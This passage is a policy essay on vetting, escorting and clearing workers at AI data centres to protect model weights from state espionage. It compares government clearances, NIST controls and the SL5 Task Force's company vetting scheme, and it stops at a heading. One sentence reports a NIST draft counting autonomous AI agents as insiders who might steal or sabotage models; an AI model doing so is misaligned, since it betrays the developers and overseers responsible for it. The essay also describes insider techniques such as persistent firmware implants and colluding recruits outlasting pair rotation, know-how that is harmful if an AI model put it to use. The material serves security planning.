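# Cleared workers, escorts and contractor maintenance at large secure computing sites

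## Who may enter a secure computing site

A secure computing site is a building, or part of one, where a government or company keeps computers whose contents it must protect from spies and saboteurs. In the United States, the rules for entering one developed around the protection of government secrets. They combine background checks on individuals, approval of their employers, inspection of the building, and supervision of anyone who must enter without having passed the checks. AI developers now have a similar problem. A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers train and run their models in data centres, the largest of which are becoming campuses that draw about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Such a campus needs electricians, cooling engineers, computer technicians and equipment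 makers' staff.

Suppose an accelerator, the specialised chip that does most of the computing in AI, fails inside a locked hall. The manufacturer sends a technician who knows the machine but has no security clearance, which is a government decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. If the hall holds classified information, the operator has three lawful ways to get the repair done: the technician can obtain a clearance, go in under escort, or wait outside while the site's own staff bring out the part. This choice comes up often, since *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes hardware failures in dense AI clusters as daily and sometimes hourly.

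Clearing a maintenance technician requires a government investigation, which the technician's employer has to request. An uncleared technician needs an escort who holds the missing clearance and knows enough about the machine to notice if the technician does something other than the repair. The site also has to wipe or disconnect the machine's storage before the technician touches the machine. Bringing the part out for repair or replacement keeps the technician out of the computer hall, but the site then needs cleared staff who can remove the part, a reliable way to wipe it, and some reason to trust the replacement.

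### Clearing people, companies and buildings

Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the rules for companies that handle US classified information. In the current online text (the eCFR), *Acronyms and Definitions* ties each level of classification to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Intelligence about sources, methods and analysis can be further controlled as sensitive compartmented information (SCI). One tier of background investigation covers Confidential and Secret, and a separate tier, for higher-risk positions, covers Top Secret and SCI.

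Under section 117.10 of the eCFR, a company may give an employee classified information only if the employee has a clearance at the right level, has signed a non-disclosure agreement and has a need-to-know. Someone who already holds the information must judge that the employee requires it for a task under a classified contract or programme. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance but no work to do in the hall therefore has no right to see the classified information there.

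The same section requires companies to limit clearance requests to the minimum their contracts need and forbids them to build up a "cache" of cleared employees. They can start the process for a new recruit early, but only after the recruit has accepted a written offer, and the job must begin within 45 days of the clearance. A company may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, and the section expressly bars requests for subcontractors' staff. So a campus operator cannot request a clearance for the accelerator maker's technician. The maker must make the request, and it needs a clearance of its own first.

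That company-level approval is called a facility clearance, although the regulation now generally uses the term "entity eligibility determination". The older name is misleading because the approval covers an organisation, not a building. According to the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the company must need classified information for a legitimate US or foreign government requirement. It cannot apply for itself, so a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. The company must exist under US law and be located in the United States or its territories. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who runs its insider threat programme must all hold clearances. Too much foreign ownership or influence disqualifies the company unless it can mitigate the risk. A main contractor needs a clearance at least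 as high as its subcontractors', even if only the subcontractors will see classified information.

These conditions fit AI developers badly. Information becomes classified when an official determines, under an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act, that it requires protection. If no official has classified a developer's weights, there is no government requirement to protect them, and so no basis for an agency to sponsor the developer for a clearance. A developer that also does classified work for an agency can get a facility clearance, but the regulation ties its employees' clearances to that work. It provides no way to clear the electricians who work in a data hall that holds commercially owned weights.

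A company with a facility clearance still needs the responsible agency to approve its safeguards before it can store classified material. Accreditation is the formal approval that a particular space meets the security standard and may hold protected information. For the most closely held intelligence, that space is a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. A US intelligence directive, ICD 705, governs how owners build and run SCIFs and how the government accredits them.

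Entry also depends on nationality, because clearances go to US citizens. In rare cases, an agency may grant a limited access authorisation to a foreign citizen with unusual skills that a contract urgently needs, if no cleared or clearable American is readily available. This authorisation goes no higher than Secret and excludes intelligence and communications security material. Some other rules use the wider category of US person, which includes citizens, lawful permanent residents and, under certain laws, people in protected immigration categories. A technician with a green card is a US person but cannot do cleared work without a limited access authorisation. A site that admits all US persons can therefore recruit people whom a site for classified work would have to escort or turn away.

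### The NIST controls on access and maintenance

Separate rules cover physical access to the machines. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of security measures. An organisation adopts the measures it wants, or that a regulation or contract requires, and fills in any blanks in their wording.

PE-2(3), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *PE-2(3) Restrict Unescorted Access*, limits unescorted access to people who meet one or more conditions that the organisation chooses from four: a clearance for all the information in the system, a formal access authorisation for all of it, a need for access to all of it, or a physical access authorisation that the organisation defines itself. Everyone else needs an escort. The first three conditions are demanding because they cover all the information, so a person cleared for half of it still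 needs an escort. The fourth is as strict or as loose as the organisation makes it, and a company could use its own background check. In the catalogue's previous revision, the control was not in any of the default sets from which organisations start, according to CSF Tools' *PE-2*, so it applied only where somebody chose to add it.

MA-5 covers people who maintain the hardware or software. In its basic form the organisation keeps a list of authorised maintainers, checks that anyone working without an escort has the required authorisation, and appoints supervisors for the rest. Those supervisors need technical competence as well as access rights. For a vendor called in at short notice, the organisation may issue credentials that work once or for a very limited time. Five enhancements tighten the basic rule:

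- MA-5(1) sets procedures for maintainers who lack a clearance or are not US citizens. A fully cleared, technically qualified member of staff escorts and supervises anyone without the needed approvals. Before that person starts, the site wipes all volatile memory (the kind that needs power to hold data) and removes or disconnects permanent storage. If it cannot, it has to devise another safeguard.
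- MA-5(2) requires maintainers of classified systems to hold clearances for the highest level, and access approvals for every compartment, of information on the system.
- MA-5(3) requires those maintainers to be US citizens.
- MA-5(4) allows cleared foreign nationals to maintain classified systems only where allied governments own and run them, alone or jointly with the United States, and only under written agreements.
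- MA-5(5) reaches people who maintain something else close by. Plant engineers and cleaners need the required authorisation if they work near the system without an escort.

MA-5(1) would admit the accelerator maker's technician under escort, but MA-5(2) and MA-5(3), read strictly, keep the same person off any machine that processes classified information. One way to reconcile them is to treat a wiped and disconnected machine as no longer classified, which makes security depend heavily on the wipe. This is awkward for accelerators because they hold model parameters in high-bandwidth memory built into the same package as the processor, so nobody can remove the memory and lock it away. Cutting the power should erase it, but a technician may need the machine running to find the fault, and a broken chip may not respond to a command to clear its memory. Guo and Tomlinson warn that badly cleared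 accelerator memory can leave remnants of sensitive data for the next user to read.

If the part is taken off site, other controls in the catalogue apply. Under MA-2, a designated official must approve the removal, and staff must first wipe the information the organisation has specified and afterwards check that security measures still work. NIST suggests that the maintenance record name the people who did the work, their escort and the parts removed or replaced. Under MA-7, an organisation can forbid on-site repair of critical systems and send the work to trusted facilities instead. If the vendor tries to diagnose the fault over a network, MA-4 requires approval, monitoring and strong authentication, and a stricter option requires the vendor's own system to be about as secure as the machine under repair.

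### Four groups of workers

People come near the computers at a secure site for different reasons, and a precaution that makes sense for one trade can be pointless for another. An intelligence service might want these people to steal model weights, plant a device or malicious code, or sabotage the site.

Construction workers have access to walls, ducts and cabling, usually before the site holds anything to steal. They can still hide a transmitter behind a panel or leave a weak point in a wall, and either may remain for the life of the building. Secure government projects use a construction security plan, intended to prevent this, that sets out who may work on the site and how inspectors monitor them. The risk changes if the owner expands in phases, because construction crews then work beside halls that are already running.

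The people who operate power and cooling equipment seldom have reason to touch a server, but sabotaging either system can put a data centre out of service. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a general draft guide to computers that control physical equipment, places building automation and physical access control systems in the same category. Where a site runs the two together, the team that maintains the chillers may also be able to reach the controls for the door locks.

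Computer technicians, who replace drives, cables and whole servers, come closest to the weights. A long training run periodically saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which it can restart after a failure. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's survey of existing standards, notes that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Anyone who takes unencrypted drives holding a checkpoint off the site has the model. Technicians can also reach the baseboard management controller, a small processor on each server that administrators use to control it remotely. This controller runs independently of the operating system and can install firmware, the low-level code that starts and manages the hardware. Malicious firmware can remain even after all the software is reinstalled and the disk is replaced.

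A vendor specialist has the same physical access while the machine is open, and brings test equipment, diagnostic software and spare parts from outside. NIST warns that maintenance tools can carry malicious code into a facility, with or without the technician's knowledge. Under MA-3, organisations therefore approve and monitor these tools, with optional inspections on arrival and checks that no tool leaves with the organisation's information on it. Operators may find it hard to demand more from vendors, because only a few companies make the key AI hardware and FAI observes that this reduces buyers' leverage.

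### What binds a commercial AI data centre

Very little of this applies to an ordinary commercial AI data centre. Part 117 covers companies that the government has cleared. SP 800-53 sets requirements for federal information systems and reaches private firms mainly through contracts, including through FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. FedRAMP's version of MA-5(1) is milder than NIST's. Its *Maintenance* guidance for the Class C baseline requires the qualified escort but not the wiping and disconnecting of storage. It also asks providers to document whether they have a nationality requirement for maintenance staff, and what it is, but does not tell them whether to have one. A data centre that trains a private developer's model and has no government customer falls outside both Part 117 and FedRAMP, so the operator's policy and its customers' contracts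 determine who may enter. FAI found that the most widely used security standards were not written with AI training in mind, which leaves developers and operators to treat their sites as traditional data centres or to improvise.

NIST began to fill this gap on 27 July 2026 with Guo and Tomlinson's draft SP 800-239. The draft responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Private firms may use it voluntarily. It covers only the computing environment and expressly leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. Its "access zone" is the network gateway through which users reach the system, not a physical entrance.

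Guo and Tomlinson write in the draft that trusted employees, contractors or administrators could steal or sabotage models, and they count autonomous AI agents as insiders too. Their remedies are almost all technical, and they propose no vetting levels or escort rules. One measure they recommend, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted and isolated during processing, even from the data centre's own operators. To the extent that it works, it reduces what a technician in the hall could take.

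In August 2026 NIST's publication page for Guo and Tomlinson listed only the July draft, with comments due by 25 September, and no revised version appears to have followed. NIST's September draft on operational technology covers some of the equipment that the July draft omits, but it is written for industry in general. The July draft is voluntary but may not remain so in practice. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that procurement rules and contracts may adopt the final text, as they adopted SP 800-53.

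There are three competing views on how a gigawatt campus should choose its staff if foreign intelligence services are trying to steal the model weights. The first is that the government should clear everyone with unescorted access, as it does for a SCIF. The second is that the company should vet staff itself, for example with the Sensitivity Levels (SenL) that the SL5 Task Force drew up for staff without clearances. The third is that the company should limit the area where anyone could reach the weights to a small guarded core and employ ordinary workers everywhere else.

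The disagreements over who may enter are largely factual. Supporters of clearances have to show that the government could clear enough tradespeople before the building is due to open, and that its investigations catch spies whom a company's checks would miss. Supporters of company vetting need evidence that an employer can spot a foreign intelligence service's recruit without the government's records. The case for a guarded core depends on how few people need to enter the inner area, what an escort can notice while a vendor's technician has a machine open, and whether a chiller mechanic outside the core can do lasting harm.

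## The case for government clearances

A foreign intelligence service that wants someone inside a data hall can recruit an existing worker or put forward its own candidate. Either way, it will look for an ordinary person with a real work history and no criminal record, so an employer's background check will find nothing wrong. The warning signs are instead debts, unexplained trips, relatives whom a foreign state could threaten, or a friend whom counterintelligence officers already know to be a spy. Supporters of government clearances argue that only a government can search for these signs properly, because it can punish applicants for lying and check their answers against intelligence files that employers may not see.

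*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard commercial check as covering little more than criminal records and past employment. A clearance investigation also covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. The applicant completes long government forms, gives fingerprints and may have to take a polygraph test, and a false answer can have legal consequences beyond losing the job. The paper concludes that commercial checks cannot identify people who are open to blackmail over money, have troubling contacts with foreign intelligence or could be coerced. This claim is too strong about money, since an employer can often buy a credit report. It is more persuasive about foreign intelligence contacts, because the best evidence of them may be in classified files.

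Gekker and colleagues cite two cases that are better evidence of the threat than of the value of government clearances. North Korean operatives used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get IT jobs at American companies, often working remotely, and a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Fingerprints and an in-person interview would probably have exposed many of the North Koreans, but a careful employer can arrange the interview without government help. Gekker and colleagues do not say what a government investigation would have found about the engineer before Google hired him.

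Sella Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm that theft or sabotage of their systems would cause, and that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. The same pressure applies to staffing. A developer whose new data hall is running late has a reason to accept a contractor's crew after minimal checks, while the official who decides on a clearance has no stake in the opening date.

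State law can also restrict how a company vets applicants. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant. The employer must disclose the scope of the inquiry, obtain written consent and let the applicant request a copy of the report, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security. A spy who applied for a job could therefore read the investigators' findings. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the Act can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. The article suggests that a federal agency could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation on access. The company would then have to act on the recommendation without seeing the evidence,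 and the employee might have no way to contest it.

### What the proposals ask for

Nevo proposes a national programme of two to three years to make Security Level 5 (SL5) achievable. SL5, the highest level on the think tank RAND's scale for AI security, means protection against the most capable states' highest-priority operations. The programme would develop the necessary tools without requiring anyone to use them, so that the tools would be ready if AI systems became strategically important.

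Nevo wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design screening for AI staff who have access to sensitive systems. It would work with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most US government background investigations. The screening would have to balance security against hiring speed and might require exceptions to employment law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules offer a precedent for such exceptions and for compulsory vetting, but not for a clearance, because reactor operators do much of the vetting themselves under federal rules.

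Nevo's plan uses clearances for a narrower purpose. Key industry staff would get them faster, so that agencies could give them classified warnings about plots to steal, alter or sabotage AI systems. Other measures are meant for cases where vetting fails. Companies would harden every interface through which their own staff reach model weights. Government teams would attack important AI systems every quarter, sometimes using an insider's credentials to test the defences against a rogue employee.

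Nevo's plans for buildings contain the strictest access rule, which would let only vetted people needed for operations enter full-scale SL5 data centres. The defence or energy department would lead construction of these centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, after trying out the methods at small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. The government would own the large sites and operate them with private partners, much as it does the energy department's national laboratories.

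Gekker and colleagues rely more on the existing clearance system. Nevo is also a senior author of their paper, so the two documents are not independent endorsements. The personnel chapter recommends that federal agencies formally sponsor AI companies for clearances, continuously share threat intelligence with them and coordinate with them during incidents. The AI Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA) could also give companies unclassified information on how foreign states target laboratory staff, which would help even companies with no cleared employees.

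Under the same recommendations, DCSA would help AI companies obtain and keep facility clearances. Each company would need facility security officers, the employees who manage its compliance with the rules and its dealings with the government. Gekker and colleagues expect many companies to need specialist firms to fill gaps in this expertise. They want companies to repeat checks periodically and whenever a person's access changes significantly, because someone who was a safe hire may later run into debt or start making unusual trips. They warn that excessive restrictions could slow research and put off talented recruits.

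The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted were less enthusiastic about government checks than the chapter might suggest. They ranked the checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of the ten most important measures. Those ten did include confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights, both of which would reduce what a dishonest worker could take.

### The sponsorship problem

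The main obstacle is that Part 117 ties clearances to classified work, and a developer's own weights are not normally classified. An operator therefore cannot get an electrician cleared to work in a hall that holds only those weights. Even if the electrician's employer found a sponsor through another contract, the electrician would have no need-to-know when replacing a power cable beside a server that holds nothing classified. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would keep the same link between clearances and classified information.

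A classified contract is the most familiar way round the problem. If an agency wants to use a model on secret data, the operator can set aside a hall for that work and get clearances for the people who run it. This protects the agency's data better than the developer's model, because it does little to secure the neighbouring halls. The developer may have trained the model in one of them and kept a copy of the weights there, which a thief could steal without entering the classified hall.

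A government partnership could cover more of the site. An agency that owns a data centre can require everyone who enters to pass its own checks, even if the weights inside are unclassified. Gekker and colleagues consider the energy department a natural partner because it already protects nuclear secrets and materials at its facilities. Such a partnership needs public money, and they estimate that SL5 would take at least five years and active support from national security agencies.

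New legislation could separate vetting from classified information. Gekker and colleagues want statutory authority and clear criteria for which AI companies must comply, how agencies enforce the rules and how they protect the trade secrets they learn. They also describe a smaller step, in which the government runs selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as searching for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. This may suit a data centre's contractors better than a full clearance, because Congress could extend it to non-citizens and to firms with no facility clearance. Just Security proposes that Congress also override California's disclosure rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

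### What Congress and the White House have provided

Two provisions of the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, deal with AI security, but neither gives developers a new way to clear their staff. The more demanding one, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI that the department acquires and to impose it on companies that develop, store or host that AI. The framework covers model weights, and its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for intelligence, military command and related work.

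Section 1513 might eventually lead to vetting rules for contractors' data halls, including halls where a company keeps the weights of a model it has sold to the department. Congress left that decision to the Secretary, who must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The section refers to insider threats only in connection with the department's own workforce. Gekker and colleagues cite what appears to be an earlier version, numbered section 1627, as an example of how legislation could address insider threats at contractors.

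The other provision requires the NSA to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. The text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) permits voluntary collaboration with companies and does not mention vetting or clearances. Congress had considered a more explicit measure, an "AI Security Playbook" in intelligence legislation. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, it would have covered clearance decisions, insider threats and the protection of weights. The site, which has a commercial interest in cleared work, concluded that "the future of AI is cleared work".

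In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump told defence, energy and intelligence leaders to develop partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, by 3 October. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, better physical security for data centres and help with personnel vetting. The memorandum is in force, but it does not entitle any company to this assistance. It also does not specify which checks the agencies would run or whether a data centre's contractors could benefit. A separate instruction calls for a plan to commission high-security government computing facilities, which could lead to something like Nevo's government-owned sites if Congress funds them.

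The AI Action Plan of 2025, which is policy rather than law, called for the data centre standards that NIST has started to draft. It also gave defence, intelligence and standards bodies the job of improving AI assurance, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). Assurance concerns whether an AI system is reliable enough to use and doesn't cover who may repair the computers.

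Section 701 of the U.S. Senate's intelligence bill, which the Intelligence Committee reported in May 2026, would create a three-year NSA pilot programme to share intelligence with AI companies that already serve the defence department or intelligence agencies. The NSA could consider whether a company has cleared staff or is willing to clear more. The pilot would give companies another reason to want cleared employees, but it would not change the rules for sponsoring them. In July, the House Intelligence Committee passed its own intelligence bill for the same fiscal year.

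### Who would need a clearance

None of these proposals would clear everyone on a gigawatt campus. Gekker and colleagues would clear employees and contractors who handle weights, training data, code or unpublished methods, with different levels of clearance for different levels of access. Just Security proposes similar tiers of vetting: simple checks of immigration status and watch lists for most staff, a review of foreign contacts for people who work with unreleased models, and the most rigorous scrutiny for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. Nevo would vet everyone who enters a site, but that rule is for government-owned SL5 sites.

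The proposals concentrate on laboratory staff and say little about the trades that keep a data centre running. The same reasoning applies to anyone who can be alone with a machine that holds weights, since an unwatched electrician can remove a drive as easily as a computer technician can. On a large campus, the most defensible version of the position would require clearances for unescorted access to the sensitive halls. Occasional visitors would have an escort, and people who work only in offices, canteens or outlying plant rooms would not need a clearance. The number of clearances would depend partly on the building's layout, since the people who maintain the pumps and electrical gear would not need to enter the halls if that equipment were outside them.

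A rule that follows the existing system would also exclude nearly all non-citizens. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are US citizens, so the figure overstates how many people a clearance requirement would exclude, but the loss could still be serious. A dispute in June 2026 gave some indication of the disruption such a rule could cause. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

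Supporters of clearances can reply that researchers seldom need to stand beside the servers, so requiring clearances to enter the halls need not stop their work. But a researcher with remote access to the model weights may be a greater danger than an electrician in the halls. A developer that clears the building's staff but exempts its researchers protects itself against only some of the people a foreign intelligence service might recruit.

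### Evidence that would count against clearances

The case depends heavily on the value of government records. Agencies could measure this by counting how often they refuse or revoke a clearance because of information that no employer could have obtained. If such cases are rare among electricians and computer technicians, a thorough company check would do nearly as well. Records are least useful against someone whom a foreign service first approaches after the investigation. If a high proportion of known spies were first approached after theirs, that would favour monitoring at work over more elaborate checks at hiring.

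Cases of cleared insiders who later leaked would weaken the claim that investigators can recognise a dangerous applicant. Long waits for clearances would be a practical objection even if the investigations worked well, because a campus that cannot open without cleared electricians may end up admitting uncleared ones under hurried exemptions. If encryption and tamper-resistant hardware improved enough to reliably stop a person in the hall from extracting usable model weights, clearances for hall staff would mainly guard against sabotage. The government would then have to justify investigating thousands of tradespeople on that ground alone.

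## The case for vetting by the company

An AI company can question its staff, guard its doors and require two people to approve any copying of a model without a government sponsor. It can also start at once, whereas a developer with no classified work cannot get its electricians cleared. People who favour company vetting accept that private investigators will miss some of what government investigators would find. They propose to narrow the gap with frequent rescreening, monitoring at work and rules against anyone being alone with the model weights.

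The most detailed plan of this kind is version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote for the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a non-profit group whose technical members include engineers from AI developers, government security specialists and data centre providers. The acknowledgements list senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

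The task force wants a developer to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, gives a target of three to six months. Meeting either target would take years of preparation, because secure halls and specialised chips have long lead times. The draft concentrates on those early steps. It is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, so it keeps NIST's wording, fills in the blanks and adds guidance.

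Thiergart and colleagues set a standard that is very hard for a private employer to meet. The adversary they describe is a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. An operation of that size can send in several job applicants and wait for one to succeed.

### The five sensitivity levels

Under the Sensitivity Levels scheme, the company gives every position a level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the position's access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for "custodians", who handle weights inside a restricted compartment. The company reviews these levels every year and whenever a job's duties or access change significantly. Hardware developers at outside firms also receive levels. A separate framework document from November 2025 contains the detailed definitions and the criteria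 for accepting or refusing people.

Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form that applicants for US security clearances fill in. The company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the person and people who know them, to judge character and reliability. Each level adds to the obligations that staff accept in writing.

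| Level | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form and interviews | Also gives notice of travel and acknowledges that sensitive actions need two people |
| SenL-5 | Disclosure form and interviews | Also follows special rules for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving |

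The company rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a job with a higher level or whose behaviour sets off an alert. The five-month difference between the lowest and highest levels is small, given how much more damage a custodian could do. Both intervals are much shorter than the several years that traditionally passed between government reinvestigations. But frequent checks of the same sources add little if the sources are poor, and a secret meeting with a foreign intelligence officer will not appear in a court record or credit report.

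Monitoring between screenings is therefore very important. At SenL-1 and SenL-2 it consists of periodic criminal record checks and audits of computer accounts. At SenL-5 the company intensively monitors how custodians use the restricted systems. A team of security, legal and human resources staff reviews warning signs and can suspend someone's access. Monitoring computer use suits researchers and system administrators, whose work leaves logs. Electricians and pipefitters leave far fewer, so the company would have to rely more on cameras, door records and the colleagues working beside them.

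The scheme allows people to start work before their vetting is complete, provided the company adds other safeguards. This helps sites that are short of staff, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure postpone the checks. The quality of the safeguards is therefore as important as the vetting.

### Entry to the Red Zones

The standard divides a site into Red Zones, where systems may process or store protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. A Red Zone is a sealed enclosure that follows the construction rules for SCIFs. Every entrance has a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that admits one authorised person at a time.

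Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone without SenL-5, including SenL-4 holders and vendors' staff, needs continuous escort by a SenL-5 holder, and the site must log everything they do. Thiergart and colleagues present these rules as their version of PE-2(3), the NIST control on unescorted access. They select NIST's "security clearances" option, but the company grants the clearance. If an escorted technician does not count as one of the two authorised people, a single repair will occupy two SenL-5 holders.

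The rule covers more people than its wording suggests, because Red Zones include every place from which someone can use the protected network. That network may extend to a developer's offices in San Francisco. Read literally, the rule would require a researcher who runs an experiment there to have either SenL-5 or a constant escort. The developer would have to give many researchers a level intended for custodians of the weights. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which Gekker and colleagues cite, advised developers to reduce the number of people with access to sensitive systems.

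Pairing workers is meant to make up for weak vetting. A foreign service that has recruited one custodian must recruit another, or hope that the colleague does not notice. NIST suggests rotating the people who share authorisation duties, so that colluders cannot choose to work together. Rotation delays them but does not stop them, because a service that plans over years could wait for two of its recruits to be paired. Suppose 200 custodians work in random pairs that change every day, and two of them work for the same foreign service. Those two would be paired about once every 199 working days. With three recruits there are three possible corrupt pairs, and the average wait falls to about 66 days.

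The standard applies a similar rule to actions on computers. Two people must approve sensitive operations on protected models, and for operations on weights, at least one approver must be a SenL-5 custodian. The system can enforce joint approval by splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither part works alone. Thiergart and colleagues justify the rule partly by the limits of private vetting against sophisticated adversaries.

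The systems with direct access to weights sit in isolated "Weight Enclaves", where a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would restrict how fast data could leave even if both people were dishonest. The draft does not set the limit, but at one megabit per second a terabyte would take about 93 days to copy out. Larger authorised transfers have to travel on encrypted drives, so staff may carry a whole model out of a hall as part of their normal work. The model's safety then depends on who controls the encryption keys.

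Some of the hardware needed to protect weights from a person in the hall does not yet exist in the form the standard requires. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the host computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. Until that changes, a company has to trust the people near the machines more than its designers would like. Thiergart's team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI developers, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile on the website of MATS, an AI safety research programme. The mock data centres could show whether ordinary maintenance is practical under the two-person rule.

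### The limits of private checks

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but they also call private vetting "inherently limited". The first open question in their draft is whether it can be enough for SL5, or whether companies will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legislation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises doubts for the same reason, noting that private companies may lack the resources or information to protect weights on their own. Although Gekker and colleagues have doubts about commercial checks, they suggest "clearance-like" mechanisms for AI companies as an alternative to full clearances. SenL could be a starting point for such a mechanism.

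The SL5 Task Force revised its web edition on 4 June 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). The revised control, *Personnel Screening*, describes two paths. The first is a formal government partnership, in which agencies use their existing powers to investigate people and decide on their access. The task force expects this path to provide the strongest assurance, but it needs the government's participation and may need new law. The second is SenL, which a company can adopt without the government, although it "would benefit greatly" from government information.

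The revision somewhat weakens the company's case. It describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of research, so the part of SenL that matters most for a data hall is unfinished. The revised control no longer mentions the Private SF-86, though the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* keeps the interviews for SenL-4 and SenL-5. The control also refers to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, while the overview still requires SenL-5 for unescorted access anywhere in a Red Zone. A developer that followed the control's narrower wording would need far fewer people at the top level.

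A company could also combine the two paths. It would interview workers, set the access rules and monitor people at work, while a government agency checked names against intelligence files. The June presidential memorandum already permits agencies to help willing companies with vetting. This arrangement would give an employer the information it most obviously lacks without making every worker wait for a full clearance, but vetting could go no faster than the agency's checks.

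### A company that accredits itself

Under ICD 705, the government accredits a SCIF. The SL5 standard gives that decision to the company's chief security officer or the manager responsible for security at the site. The SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* keeps this arrangement in the June web edition. Self-accreditation saves time because the company does not have to find a sponsoring agency or wait for its inspectors. But the person who signs the accreditation works for the company that wants the hall to open. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

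Recent reports suggest that OpenAI faces pressure to put speed ahead of security. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with the company said that employees had complained for years about lax controls. Some employees left meetings with leaders believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and has restricted access to sensitive work. It also says that its main code repository, which many employees could read, does not contain model weights.

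In October, federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. AsiaOne reports that the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. If the allegations are true, the company had hired or kept someone with the kind of foreign tie that SenL is meant to reveal. But OpenAI itself found the recorder, and surveillance video showed a man looking behind the television where it was hidden. The case is therefore a reason to search rooms and monitor employees as well as screen them.

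AI companies have also begun to tighten security without waiting for the US government. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times investigation. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community to monitor its own staff, and says it runs strict vetting and insider-risk monitoring. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people, but they cannot bring their old agencies' files with them. These measures also mostly concern offices, and a company with a well-guarded headquarters may still rent a data hall where a contractor decides who works at night.

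Because the standard is voluntary, a developer can also ignore it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have made no public security commitments. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of AI developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Outside auditors could partly answer this objection if customers or insurers insisted on them, but auditors would have no more access to intelligence files than the company does.

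### Privacy law

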